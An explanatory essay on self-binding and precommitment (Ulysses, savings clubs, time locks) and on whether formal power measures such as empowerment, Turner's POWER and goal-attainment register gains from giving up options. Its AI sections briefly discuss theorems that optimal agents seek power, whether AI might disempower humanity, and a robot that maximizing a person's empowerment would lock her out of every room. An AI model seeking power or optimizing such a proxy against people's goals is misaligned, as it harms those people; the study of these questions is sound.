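# Self-binding and power: when giving up options increases control, and whether formal measures of power notice

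## Options, control and self-binding: the basic notions

Self-binding is an agent's deliberate removal of some of its own later options. The standard example is Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) at the mast. In Homer's *Odyssey*, he has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, and he wants to hear the song and survive. On the goddess Circe's advice, he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he begs for release. He does beg, but they add more rope and untie him only when the ship is out of earshot.

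Ulysses has himself tied up so that he can hear the Sirens' song and still get home. While the song lasts, he can do less than anyone else on board, since his men can row, steer or untie him and he can only frown and nod. Yet he alone both hears the song and gets home. The rowers pass the island deaf, and a listener with free hands would have died on the Sirens' shore. Whether being tied up increases his power depends on how power is defined. He has lost nearly all of it if power is how much he can do at that moment, but he has gained some if it is the ability to get what he set out to get. The same puzzle arises with armies that take away their soldiers' choice to run, governments that make some laws they cannot change themselves, and firms that expose themselves to lawsuits. It also matters for the formal measures, several of them from AI research, that equate an agent's power with the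 number of its options or with its influence over future states.

### Options, binding and control

An agent's *option set* is the set of actions it can still take at a given moment. A diner can order any dish on the menu or nothing, but once the kitchen closes, her option set is smaller. So a claim that someone has many options is incomplete unless it specifies a time.

*Self-binding* is when an agent deliberately removes some of its own later options or makes them less attractive. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Explaining Social Behavior*, calls it precommitment and adds that it has to change something in the outside world, in a way that the agent cannot undo at once and for free. One of his examples is a person who means to save for Christmas, keeps dipping into the account, and so joins a savings club that allows no early withdrawals. She might instead choose an account that charges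 a penalty for them. The club removes the option of early withdrawal, whereas the penalty only makes it more expensive. In *Rational Self-Commitment*, the philosopher Bruno Verbeek attributes to Elster a stricter definition that covers only the club. It requires the agent's later alternatives to be a proper subset of what they would otherwise have been, meaning that some are removed and none are added. In practice the distinction is blurred, since a heavy enough penalty prevents withdrawals as effectively as a ban.

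Self-binding often works whether or not anyone else knows about it, as with Elster's example of the drinker who keeps his liquor in a safe with a timer. A bank that fits a time lock to its vault uses the same mechanism against other people. A robber who knows that the manager cannot open the vault has no reason to threaten the manager. The bank's lock is a *commitment*, which is self-binding meant to change what someone else expects and therefore does. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) gives the vault example in *An Essay on Bargaining*. He thought that tying one's hands is a "needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it.

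Philosophers often use the word "commitment" more broadly. Chrisoula Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* describes it as treating certain options as off the table, such as packing a box of Twinkies for lunch. Schelling reported in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he later applied the strategy to problems of self-management. The two uses involve much the same act but differ in whose behaviour the agent is trying to change.

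*Effective control* is how far an agent can bring about the outcomes it aims at, given how others and its own later self will actually behave. A *later self* is the same person at a later time, when preferences or judgement may differ. Suppose the Christmas saver knows that she raids her savings every October. An ordinary account gives her the larger option set throughout the autumn, but the club gives her more effective control over December, because she will have money left for presents only under the club's rules. A saver with perfect self-discipline would have the same control over December either way.

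### What self-binding is not

Ulysses at the mast has very few options, like a prisoner, but he chose to be tied there. Elster applies the same distinction to what states do. In 1996 Missouri opened a list on which compulsive gamblers could enter their own names, and the state then banned them for life from its casino riverboats. This is self-binding with the state's help. When a state makes everyone wait before buying a gun or getting a divorce, the delay may help some people in the same way, but they did not ask for it, and Elster classes it as paternalism. Counting the options people lose might not distinguish the two cases.

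Choosing one option while leaving the others open is not self-binding either. A dieter who declines dessert can still change her mind a minute later. If she instead goes to a restaurant where guests have to order dessert at the start of the meal, she binds herself, because she can't order it later. Every choice uses some time or money and so rules out some other option, but the purpose of self-binding is to rule options out.

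Firm resolutions are hard to distinguish from self-binding, because they too aim at one's own later conduct. In Verbeek's example, a modern suburban Ulysses walks home from the office past his favourite bar, the Sirens. He would rather have dinner with Penelope, but he expects to want a beer once his friends call him over. Taking another route would be self-binding. He could instead simply decide to wave and walk on, which would not physically prevent him from going in. The philosopher Scott Shapiro has argued that a genuine decision does remove the option, because once a question is settled there is nothing left to choose. Verbeek replies that if this were so, deciding would completely cure weakness of will, and nobody could be at fault for breaking a genuine decision. He holds that the decision makes entering the bar irrational but still possible.

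How much a resolution can achieve is disputed. Andreou's *Dynamic Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) lists Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen among those who hold that a rational agent can sometimes stick to a plan against her current preferences, and raises the possibility that paying to eliminate one's alternatives is then needlessly roundabout. Elster is more doubtful, and argues that somebody who misbehaves when drunk does better to skip the office party than to attend it with good intentions. Paglieri's *Ulysses' will* (2012) treats external constraints as a proper form of self-control, though not of willpower. The difference between resolution and self-binding matters for the question about power because a successfully resolute agent gets the outcome and keeps all her options, while an agent who binds herself gives up options to get it.

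### The presumption that more options are never worse

People ordinarily assume that an additional option can do no harm. Elster's *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) grants that they are usually right. Most people would rather have more money, more occupations open to them, and a wider range of possible marriage partners. *Dworkin on Choice*, a set of Pomona College course notes, gives the reasoning behind the assumption. A person who wants the added option is better off, and a person who doesn't want it is no worse off, since she can ignore it. Gerald Dworkin, the philosopher whose article the notes summarize, thought this conclusion was false.

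In a well-known objection about the burden of choosing, the psychologist Barry Schwartz grants that a shopper can ignore the 273 versions of cereal she has never tried, but argues that abundant choice often makes people miserable. This objection concerns happiness, since a shopper might find the cereal aisle exhausting and still leave with the box she came for. In self-binding cases, by contrast, the extra option reduces what the agent manages to bring about.

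Giving up an option can increase control because the advice to ignore unwanted options takes two things for granted. One is that the agent will choose well later. Telling the saver that she can ignore the option to withdraw in October assumes that she will ignore it when October comes, which is just what she doubts. Choosing well also requires a standard, and the earlier and later selves may not share one. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, and the answer is less obvious than the story makes it look.

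A predictable change of preference is not by itself a reason to distrust the later choice. Verbeek gives the example of Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls revolting but has noticed that slightly older boys do not. Mark expects to change in the same way, and he would be foolish to bind himself against it, since what is good for a boy of sixteen is not always good for a boy of eleven. Unlike the commuter, who has grounds for distrusting his judgement outside the bar, Mark has no grounds for distrusting his judgement at sixteen. So the condition fails only when there is some reason to think the later choice will be a mistake, and people may disagree about whether there is.

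The presumption also depends on nobody else reacting to what the agent can do. A bank manager who can open the vault may have excellent judgement and no wish to open it for a robber, but the ability harms her because the robber knows she has it. She cannot protect herself by privately ignoring the option, since the threat is meant to make opening the vault worthwhile. Schelling's paradox, that a bargainer's power over an opponent may depend on the power to bind himself, starts from situations like this one.

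Where both conditions hold, an unwanted option is harmless, apart from the bother of considering it. Either condition can fail without the other. A drinker alone in a cabin may do better with a locked cupboard, even though nobody is reacting to him. Even a very prudent bank manager may do better with a time lock on the safe, because robbers have less reason to threaten someone who can't open it.

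### Before, during and after the binding

Whether self-binding looks like a gain or a loss depends partly on when one judges it. Schelling's example is the "right" to be sued, which textbooks list with the right to sue as a legal privilege of corporations. Because a company can be sued, it can make promises that others can rely on, and so borrow money or enter a contract. The right seems a liability in retrospect if someone does sue, but the company needed it to do business.

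That example has three separate stages. Before any binding, the agent has the *power to commit*, which is the ability to bind oneself, whatever purpose the binding serves. The agent then commits. Once bound, the agent has fewer options or options with greater drawbacks.

| | Ulysses | The Christmas saver | A company that borrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Having the power to commit** | He has a rope, a mast and an obedient crew | A savings club will take her as a member | A lender could sue it |
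| **Committing** | The crew tie the knots | She joins the club | It signs the loan contract |
| **Being bound** | The Sirens sing and he cannot move | October comes and she cannot withdraw | It must repay or face the lender in court |

The power to commit is itself an additional option. Before he is tied up, Ulysses can do everything that a captain without rope can do, and he can also have himself tied up. An agent that can bind itself therefore has more options than an otherwise identical agent that cannot, however options are counted. This comparison is easy to confuse with one between the bound agent and the same agent left unbound, in which the bound agent has fewer options.

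Not everyone has the power to bind themselves. In Schelling's account, whether a bargainer can find a device that works depends on who the parties are, where they live, and what the law and other institutions allow. Andreou similarly observes that procrastinators may be entirely serious about changing and still have no suitable device within easy reach. Elster notes that any helpers must be independent of the person who instructs them, since otherwise he could revoke the instructions. Ulysses' scheme works because his crew, who usually obey him, do not obey him while they sail past the Sirens.

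Being bound is also usually temporary. The crew untie Ulysses after they pass the island, the savings club pays out in December, and the company eventually clears its debt. A judgement about how much Ulysses lost by being bound will depend on whether it covers only his time at the mast or the whole voyage.

### Who binds whom

The cases so far have mostly involved a single agent binding itself, but a group can also bind its members. Schelling reports that Yale had a rule barring instructors from changing a course grade once they had recorded it. He thought this protected the faculty, because there is little point in pressing an instructor who cannot give way.

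In the story of the Sirens, Ulysses bound himself to the mast, but Elster (2000) points out in his preface that he also bound others by putting wax in the rowers' ears. Elster had once been enthusiastic about describing political constitutions as a society's way of binding itself. The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip objected that in politics people only ever try to bind others, and Elster came to think this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He writes elsewhere that when a community seems to bind itself, majorities are often binding minorities, and the present generation is binding future ones.

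The term "self-binding" needs some care when applied to a group, because a rule can bind members who didn't want it. An instructor may have argued for the grade rule and be glad of it when a student pleads with her, or she may see it as an imposition that suits her colleagues better than her. She loses the same option either way. The university's effective control can grow while hers shrinks, so anyone who claims that a rule has increased power has to specify whether they mean the power of the group or of the members the rule binds.

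## How formal measures score an agent's options

Judging whether self-binding has raised or lowered someone's power requires a way to measure power. Economists have written formulas that rank sets of options by the freedom or flexibility they offer, and AI researchers have written formulas that score how much an agent can do from a given state of the world. Suppose a traveller stands at a crossroads where four roads lead to four different towns, and she will settle in whichever town she reaches. The two kinds of formula rest on different ideas, but both give her a lower score if one of the roads closes. The score falls by the same amount whether a landslide closed the road or she blocked it herself, because the formulas don't take into account why an option is gone.

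### Counting the options

An *option-counting measure* ranks situations by how many options or reachable outcomes they contain. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) shows that simple counting is the only rule for comparing the freedom of choice offered by different option sets that satisfies three plausible axioms.

Their first axiom ranks all single-option sets as equal in freedom, since none offers a choice. The second ranks a set of two options above either option alone. Under the third, adding the same new option to two sets does not change which offers more freedom, or whether they are tied.

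The counting rule follows in a few steps. The north road alone ties with the south road alone, so adding the east road to both means {north, east} ties with {south, east}. By the same reasoning, {south, east} ties with {south, west}, and replacing one road at a time shows that any two sets of equal size tie. Larger sets rank higher because {north, east} ranks above {north}, and adding the same further roads to both sets preserves the ranking.

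Pattanaik and Xu called the rule naive. Van Hees explains in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (2004) that they regarded their result as a kind of impossibility theorem and concluded that at least one axiom had to be dropped. In their counterexample, a train alone ranks equal to a blue car alone, so adding a red car to both makes {train, red car} equal to {blue car, red car}, although two cars of different colours offer hardly any choice. The economist Amartya Sen objected to the first axiom instead. Someone who may only hop home on one leg seems less free than someone who may only walk, though each has exactly one option.

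Van Hees answers that preferences matter to how valuable freedom is but aren't needed to measure how much of it there is. On that view, a count of Ulysses' options at the mast could correctly measure his freedom of choice and still reveal little about whether he gets what he wants.

### Allowing for a change of taste

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and one option from it later, as a diner might book a restaurant on Monday and order a dish on Friday. A diner with a preference for flexibility ranks every menu at least as high as any shorter menu contained in it. She may also strictly prefer a menu with both fish and steak to a menu with either alone. This makes sense if she doesn't yet know which she will want on Friday, since if she knew, a menu with only that dish would serve her just as well.

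Such a person acts as if she had a list of tastes that she might turn out to have, found the best item on the menu under each of them, and added up the results. With a probability attached to each taste, the value of a menu A is

V(A) = Σ p(t) × max u(x, t)

where the sum runs over the possible tastes t and the maximum over the dishes x on the menu. Suppose the diner is equally likely to crave fish or steak, and that the dish she craves is worth 10 to her and the other one 4. Either dish alone is worth 7 on average, while the menu with both is worth 10. Adding cold porridge, worth 1 whatever her mood, raises the count from two to three but leaves the value at 10.

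The formula assumes that on Monday the diner is content to let Friday's taste decide, so a shorter menu can never be strictly better. It therefore cannot represent the Christmas saver's choice of the club. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) later extended the model to people who sometimes prefer the smaller menu.

### Empowerment

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed measuring an agent's influence over its surroundings in bits, and called the quantity *empowerment*. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use a corkscrew to illustrate the motive. Most people would rather own one, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. An animal cannot work out how each choice will affect its survival, so a general preference for being prepared might substitute for that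 calculation. Researchers also wanted artificial agents to decide what to do without being given a task. Both purposes required a formula that did not depend on any particular goal.

Empowerment depends only on the *channel*, the table that gives the probability of each later state after each action. In information theory, such a table describes a communication line. The agent sends a message by acting, and an observer who sees only the later state tries to work out which action it took. The more the observer can work out, the more influence the actions have.

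The calculation starts from entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a draw from four equally likely towns has 2. The *mutual information* between the action A and the later state S is the uncertainty about the state, less whatever uncertainty remains for someone who knows the action:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

This quantity depends on how often the agent takes each action. An agent that always takes the same road transmits nothing, because the observer could have predicted the result. Empowerment is the largest value that any way of choosing could produce, which engineers call the capacity of the channel:

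empowerment = max I(A; S), over all probability distributions p(a) on the actions

At the crossroads, the traveller sends the most information by choosing among the four roads with equal probability. An observer is then 2 bits uncertain about where she will end up, and learning which road she took removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If one road is closed, her empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Salge and colleagues show that whenever each action has one definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

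So empowerment counts results rather than options. If two of the four roads led to the same town, the traveller would have four options but only three destinations, and her empowerment would be 1.58 bits. If fog made every road equally likely to bring her to any of the towns, she would still have four options, but her empowerment would be zero. The original definition is stricter still, since it counts only effects that the agent can perceive with its own sensors.

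The result also depends on the *horizon*, the number of steps the measure covers. In an early test, Klyubin and his coauthors put an agent in a maze where it could move in one of four directions or stay put at each step. Five steps allow 5⁵, or 3,125, sequences of moves. On open ground, these sequences end on only 61 different squares, so the agent's empowerment is about 5.9 bits. Empowerment is lower near walls because the agent can reach fewer squares.

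Empowerment does not depend on what the agent is likely to do. Salge and colleagues stress that the maximum assumes a controller free to act in any way. A drinker and a teetotaller in front of the same open drinks cupboard therefore have the same empowerment, even though they are likely to act differently. The measure was always meant as a proxy for doing well, but Salge and colleagues acknowledge that it is a poor one when a goal lies in a state with little empowerment, because an agent that maximizes its empowerment will not seek out that goal.

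### POWER

Some researchers expected intelligent agents to seek power whatever their goals, while others thought this expectation projected human instincts onto machines. To establish what could be proved, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They point out that most goals are harder to pursue under restraint, "and so a physically restrained person has little power".

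Their agent moves between states by choosing actions. Each state carries a reward, and a *reward function*, which assigns a reward to every state, stands for a goal. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what to do in each state. Later rewards count for less, shrinking by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, with every step. For a given reward function R, let V(s, R) be the largest total of discounted rewards that any policy could collect starting from state s. Then

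POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and had no control over that. The fraction in front converts the total reward into something like a reward per step, which keeps the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the traveller's reward for living in each town is an independent random number between 0 and 1. She goes to the best of the four towns, where her reward averages 4/5. With three roads open the average is 3/4, with two it is 2/3, and with one it is 1/2. Turner and colleagues compute the same 2/3 for an agent that can choose between two states to stay in, and the same 1/2 for an agent stuck in one. Kreps's formula also takes the best available result under each possible standard and then averages, but its standards are tastes rather than reward functions.

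Turner and colleagues consider POWER an improvement on empowerment, partly because it doesn't need an arbitrary horizon. They describe a state whose empowerment depends on whether the horizon is an odd or even number of steps, so it never converges as the horizon grows. They also describe two states with equal empowerment at every horizon, although only one lets the agent choose an early reward and a late reward independently. POWER generally ranks that state higher. They concede that a version of empowerment defined over whole sequences of states might also rank it higher.

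A drawback of POWER is that it assumes agents act optimally. Some policy would have a person buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that this person has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a variant that replaces the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows about.

POWER is better known for the theorems built on it than for its definition. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these theorems do not show that AI systems would go as far as disempowering humanity, since an agent can find power useful and still care too much about other things to seize it. His argument concerns what agents would do to get power, so one could accept it and still use POWER to measure how much power they have.

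### Goal attainment

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) sought an objective that would lead an AI system to increase and protect people's power without knowing what they want. They considered empowerment but found that it lacked a clear connection to achieving goals. They instead propose a *goal-attainment measure*, which considers many possible goals and adds up the probability that a person would reach each one if she pursued it.

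A goal here is a set of states in which the person would have what she wants. Her capability C(s, g) in state s for goal g comes from a rule applied one step at a time. It is 1 if s already satisfies the goal, and 0 if everything has ended without satisfying it. Otherwise it is γ times the average capability in the next state. The result is the probability that she reaches the goal, with a discount for delay. Her individual power is

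I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the possible goals g.

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from axioms. Power should depend only on how attainable a person's goals are, not on which goals they are, and a goal she cannot reach adds nothing. They use a logarithm because the power from activities that don't affect each other should add up. The exponent ζ reflects a preference for reliability and must exceed 1; they suggest 2. With that value, a person who can attain any of four goals for certain has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. Someone with an even chance at each of eight goals has log₂(8 × 0.5²) = 1 bit, although the probabilities add up to four in both cases.

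The most important difference from POWER lies in how the person behaves. Heitzig and Potham compute each probability from a model of what she would actually do in pursuit of the goal, including her mistakes and what she expects of other people. If she pursues every goal perfectly, the difference disappears at the crossroads. Leaving out the discount for delay, and drawing her possible tastes in the same way as her rewards, the measures give the following scores:

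| Measure | Four roads | Three roads |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | 4 | 3 |
| Flexibility | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Empowerment | 2 bits | about 1.58 bits |
| POWER | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Goal attainment | 2 bits | about 1.58 bits |

### Why removing options never raises the score

The drop from four roads to three illustrates a general result. Let B be a set of options, and let A be the set that remains after some are removed. Suppose the channel is *held fixed*, meaning that each remaining action leads to the same later states with the same probabilities as before.

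For the counting rule the result is immediate, because A is part of B and cannot have more members.

For empowerment, take any way of choosing among the actions in A. It is also a way of choosing among the actions in B, one that happens to give the missing actions a probability of zero. Since the channel is the same, it transmits the same number of bits in both cases. The maximum for B therefore covers everything that the maximum for A covers, and possibly more, so

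max I(A; S) with the smaller set ≤ max I(A; S) with the larger set

Removing options cannot raise an agent's POWER. Under any given reward function, every policy the agent can follow after the removal was available before and earns the same rewards, so the best attainable total cannot rise. Since this holds for every reward function, the average of these totals cannot rise either. Kreps's formula behaves the same way, with tastes in place of reward functions.

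Removing an option can leave an agent's score on these measures unchanged, but cannot raise it. For example, if two roads lead to the same town, closing one removes an option without reducing the traveller's empowerment.

All of these arguments compare one maximum with another, and they fail for a measure that depends on what the agent would actually do. A person might have four goals, each with a button that achieves it for certain, and a fifth button that does nothing useful but that she presses by mistake 40% of the time. Her goal-attainment score, with ζ at 2, is log₂(4 × 0.6²), or about 0.53 bits. If the fifth button is removed and she then always presses the right one, her score rises to 2 bits. Her empowerment falls from log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits, to 2. The proof therefore covers the goal-attainment measure only for someone who pursues every goal as well as possible, and the same limit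 applies to the variant of POWER for imperfect agents.

The proof also assumes that the outcomes of the remaining actions are *held fixed*. This is true for the traveller, because the remaining roads still lead to the same places. It may be false for the bank manager with the time lock, because robbers react to the lock, which can change the probabilities of the states her remaining actions lead to. Her score could then rise or fall. The assumption has to be checked for each case of self-binding, since it can't be established by the mathematics alone.

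### Influence over things that do not matter

Even when the channel stays fixed, an agent can have a great deal of influence and still be unable to get anything it wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example. A person stands in a hub with four rooms leading off it. Her goal is to enter one particular room, which could be any of the four. On each of her three moves, she can try to enter a room, flip one of seven switches on a board, or wait. A robot can either leave the switches working and lock the rooms, or open the rooms and freeze the switches.

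With the rooms locked, each of her moves can have eight outcomes (any of seven flips, or nothing). Three moves give 8³, or 512, possible histories, and log₂ 512 is 9 bits. With the rooms open, she can enter any of the four on her first, second or third move, after which she stays there, or she can wait in the hub throughout. That makes 4 × 3 + 1, or 13, histories and about 3.70 bits.

| | Switches work, rooms locked | Rooms open, switches frozen |
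|---|---|---|
| Possible histories | 512 | 13 |
| Empowerment | 9 bits | about 3.70 bits |
| Goals she can attain | none | all four |
| Goal attainment | log₂ 0, or minus infinity | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |

A robot that tried to maximize the person's empowerment would lock the rooms. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the gap in empowerment between locked and open rooms grows without limit as the number of switches and moves increases. They measure empowerment over whole histories, but the 2005 definition, which uses only the final state, gives the same ranking. After three moves, the board can be in any of 64 arrangements, which is 6 bits, while with the rooms open the person can be in any of five places, which is about 2.32 bits.

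POWER could be higher for the switches or for the rooms, depending on which reward functions enter the average. If every state of the world gets its own random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent is patient (γ close to 1), the switches score higher. She can eventually reach any of 128 arrangements of the board, and the best of 128 draws averages about 0.99, compared with 5/6 for the hub and four rooms. If only the rooms carry rewards, locking them reduces POWER to zero, and opening them raises it to 4/5. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of distribution matters. Some distributions even give a dead end the highest score.

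The link between influence and attainment runs in one direction only, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with a chain of inequalities. Its middle term is what they call *goal revelation*, the number of bits that someone watching the person could learn about which goal she was pursuing. Writing G for her goal, A for her actions and ξ for the sequence of states that results, the chain is

B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ empowerment

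I(A → ξ) is the information that passes from her actions to states under her actual behaviour. It cannot exceed her empowerment, which is the maximum of this quantity over all the ways she could act. Goal revelation cannot exceed I(A → ξ), because her goal affects the world only through her actions.

The remaining term, B, is a minimum that follows from attainment. Suppose there are N equally likely goals and no sequence of states satisfies two of them. An observer can then guess that she wanted whichever goal she achieved. If she usually succeeds, the guess is usually right, and a standard result called Fano's inequality converts its accuracy into bits. Her average rate of success is at least q = 2^I / N, where I is her individual power, and for q of at least 1/N

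B = log₂ N − h(q) − (1 − q) log₂(N − 1)

where h(q) is the entropy of an event with probability q. For lower values of q, B is zero. With the rooms open, q is 1 and the chain reads 2 ≤ 2 ≤ 2 ≤ 3.70. With the rooms locked it reads 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 9. A person who can reliably attain many goals must have at least a certain amount of empowerment, but no amount of empowerment guarantees that she can attain even one.

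Goal revelation can also be high without attainment. Suppose a lift has buttons for two floors, and each button takes it to the labelled floor 90% of the time and otherwise leaves it where it is. Watching where the lift goes reveals 0.9 bits about where the passenger wanted to be. If an electrician swaps the wires, the lift's movement still reveals 0.9 bits, but a passenger who trusts the labels never reaches the floor they want. This is a weaker objection to empowerment than the switchboard, because a passenger who noticed the swap could press the other button, while the person in the hub could know everything about the switches and still not get into a room.

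Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that real situations often resemble the switchboard because people's goals are coarse compared with the world. Someone may care whether a room is clean, for example, without caring where each speck of dust lies. They also compared the measures in 50,000 randomly generated situations where each of five outcomes was somebody's possible goal and no influence was wasted. They divided these situations into 1,000 groups of 50. The measures tended to rise and fall together, but the situation with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in only 57.8% of the groups.

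## Ulysses contracts: binding one's later self

A *Ulysses contract* is an arrangement a person makes now to keep herself from doing something she expects to want to do later. Whether it gives her more control depends on why she distrusts her later choice and whether that distrust is justified.

### Reasons and devices

Elster's *Ulysses Revisited* separates people's reasons for binding themselves from the devices they use. The reasons are passion, changes of preference, and two kinds of time-inconsistency, in which a plan that looks best beforehand no longer looks best when it is time to act. Someone who fears losing his composure may handle an embarrassing matter by telephone. A student who expects to grow stingier with age might give money away while she still wants to. A person who plans to start a diet on Monday may, every Monday, prefer to put it off until the next.

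*Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster 2003) examines the traditional view that precommitment is a calm decision made to prevent later emotional ones. That view is too simple because, although people bind themselves against their own anger, some also commit themselves to getting angry so that others will give way.

The simplest way to bind one's later self is to remove the option. Schelling (1978), in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, mentions people who have had their jaws wired shut. He also describes smokers who carry no cigarettes and so have to beg for them, which makes smoking harder without ruling it out. Another way is to impose a delay. Schelling (1984), in *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, advises people to require themselves to give notice before any relapse, and to let themselves withdraw the notice. Even a strong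 craving may pass before the notice period ends.

Ignorance can also protect people from their later selves. After winning the civil war, Julius Caesar found folders of letters that supposed neutrals had sent to his enemy Pompey. He burned them, and Seneca explains that Caesar, though slow to anger, preferred not to risk it. Finally, a person can enlist others, as Ulysses did. A child with a loose tooth can tie a string to it and hand the other end to a friend, who won't lose his nerve at the last moment.

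### Plans that the later self will not follow

People may have a reason to bind themselves even if nothing surprising happens. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer with a fixed stock, such as a legacy, to use up over a period. She plans how much to consume at each date, discounting the enjoyment at each one according to how far away it is. When she looks at the plan again a month later, she has learned nothing new, but every remaining date is a month closer, and she applies her discounts to the new distances.

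Strotz proved that she will confirm her plan only if the discount shrinks by a constant proportion with each unit of time. Writing λ(t) for the weight she gives to a date t units away, the condition is

λ(t) = kᵗ

for some constant k. The relative weight of two future dates then stays the same as they approach. In Strotz's illustration, someone deciding in 1956 how to divide her spending between 1957 and 1958 makes the same decision that she would make in 1957. Under any other discount function the relative weights shift, and she abandons a plan that was best when she made it. Strotz supposed that most people are born overvaluing whatever is close. They resolve to start saving next month, after satisfying a few current desires, and next month they resolve it again.

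A consumer who foresees this can precommit, by making departures from the plan impossible or by arranging a penalty for them. Or she can follow what Strotz called consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those she will actually carry out. If she faces no uncertainty, she will always prefer to precommit, since consistent planning makes her give up every plan she can't trust herself to follow. As an example of precommitment, Strotz said that he had his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest.

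Economists often describe the overvaluation of the present with two numbers, beta and delta. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, trace this model to Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak in 1968, and to later work by David Laibson. Where u₀ is the enjoyment a person gets today, u₁ the enjoyment she gets one period from now, and so on, she acts so as to maximize

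u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Delta (δ) represents ordinary impatience and discounts each period by the same proportion relative to the one before. Beta (β) is an extra discount on everything that is not immediate. If β is 1, the formula meets Strotz's condition. If β is less than 1, the person is *present-biased*, meaning she discounts more between today and tomorrow than between tomorrow and the day after. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, takes 0.7 as a typical estimate of β.

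Suppose the Christmas saver from earlier would get 8 units of enjoyment immediately from spending her savings in October, or 10 in December if she left them alone. Her β is 0.7, and δ is 1 for simplicity.

| | Spending in October | Presents in December |
|---|---|---|
| **Her valuation in September** | 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| **Her valuation in October** | 8 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |

In September she wants to leave the money alone, but in October she will spend it if she can. An ordinary account lets her do either, so she ends up with the outcome she valued at 5.6 in September. The savings club only lets her leave the money alone, which gives her the outcome she valued at 7. Judged by her September preferences, she does better with fewer options.

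The club helps only if spending in October is worth between 7 and 10 to her. If it were worth less than 7, she would resist the temptation without the club. If it were worth more than 10, she would already agree in September that spending was the better use of the money. Between 7 and 10, she wants in September to save but would spend in October if she could, so binding herself improves the outcome.

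### When a temptation costs something even if she resists it

In the beta-delta model, an option does no harm unless the later self takes it. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, count the effort of resisting as well. A woman chooses a restaurant in the morning and a dish at lunchtime. In the morning she would rather have the vegetarian dish, but she knows that by lunch she will crave a hamburger. Each dish x has a value u(x), which is how good it would be if it were the only dish on the menu, and a temptation value v(x), which is how strongly she will be drawn to it at lunchtime. A menu A is worth

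U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where both maxima run over the dishes on the menu. At lunch she picks the dish with the highest sum of u and v, a compromise between her judgement and her craving. The formula then subtracts the temptation value of the most tempting dish, whether or not she eats it.

Suppose the vegetarian dish has a u of 10 and a v of 0, while the hamburger has a u of 4 and a v of 3. A vegetarian restaurant is worth 10 to her. A restaurant that serves both is worth 7. She still orders the vegetarian dish, because 10 is more than 4 + 3, but resisting the hamburger reduces the value by 3. If the hamburger's pull, v, were 8 instead, she would order it, because 4 + 8 is more than 10. The menu would then be worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as a menu with only hamburgers.

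If she would have given in, choosing the vegetarian restaurant increases her control by changing what she eats. If she would have resisted, she eats the same lunch in either restaurant and is only spared the effort of resisting. Her effective control over her diet is then the same, unless a peaceful lunch is itself one of the things she wants. People can therefore have good reason to remove an option even when doing so gives them no more control.

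Gul and Pesendorfer derive their formula from an assumption about merging menus. If a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then a menu that combines them ranks no higher than A and no lower than B. The combined menu can rank below A because B may add a temptation, whereas Kreps's diner, who values flexibility, would never rank it below A. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that real temptations may not always fit this assumption, since many small ones might add up and make the combined menu worse than either original.

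Gul and Pesendorfer also disagree with Strotz about who benefits. His consumer has different preferences at different times, so removing an option usually pleases one self and harms another. The woman at lunch has the same preferences throughout, and she is better off without the hamburger as an option. Gul and Pesendorfer complain that economists who use the beta-delta model generally judge a person's welfare by the preferences of her earliest self. Those economists might conclude that a higher cigarette tax would benefit a smoker who would never choose it. If Gul and Pesendorfer's own model implied that smokers should want the tax, and smokers voted against it, they would count the vote as evidence against the model.

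Yet the two models often predict the same behaviour. In problems with a limited number of options and dates, Gul and Pesendorfer's model can reproduce everything a present-biased agent does if temptation is made so strong that she always gives in. Someone who watched the saver join the club in September, or spend her savings in October without it, could not tell whether she was one person protecting herself from temptation or an earlier self restricting a later one.

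### Savings trials

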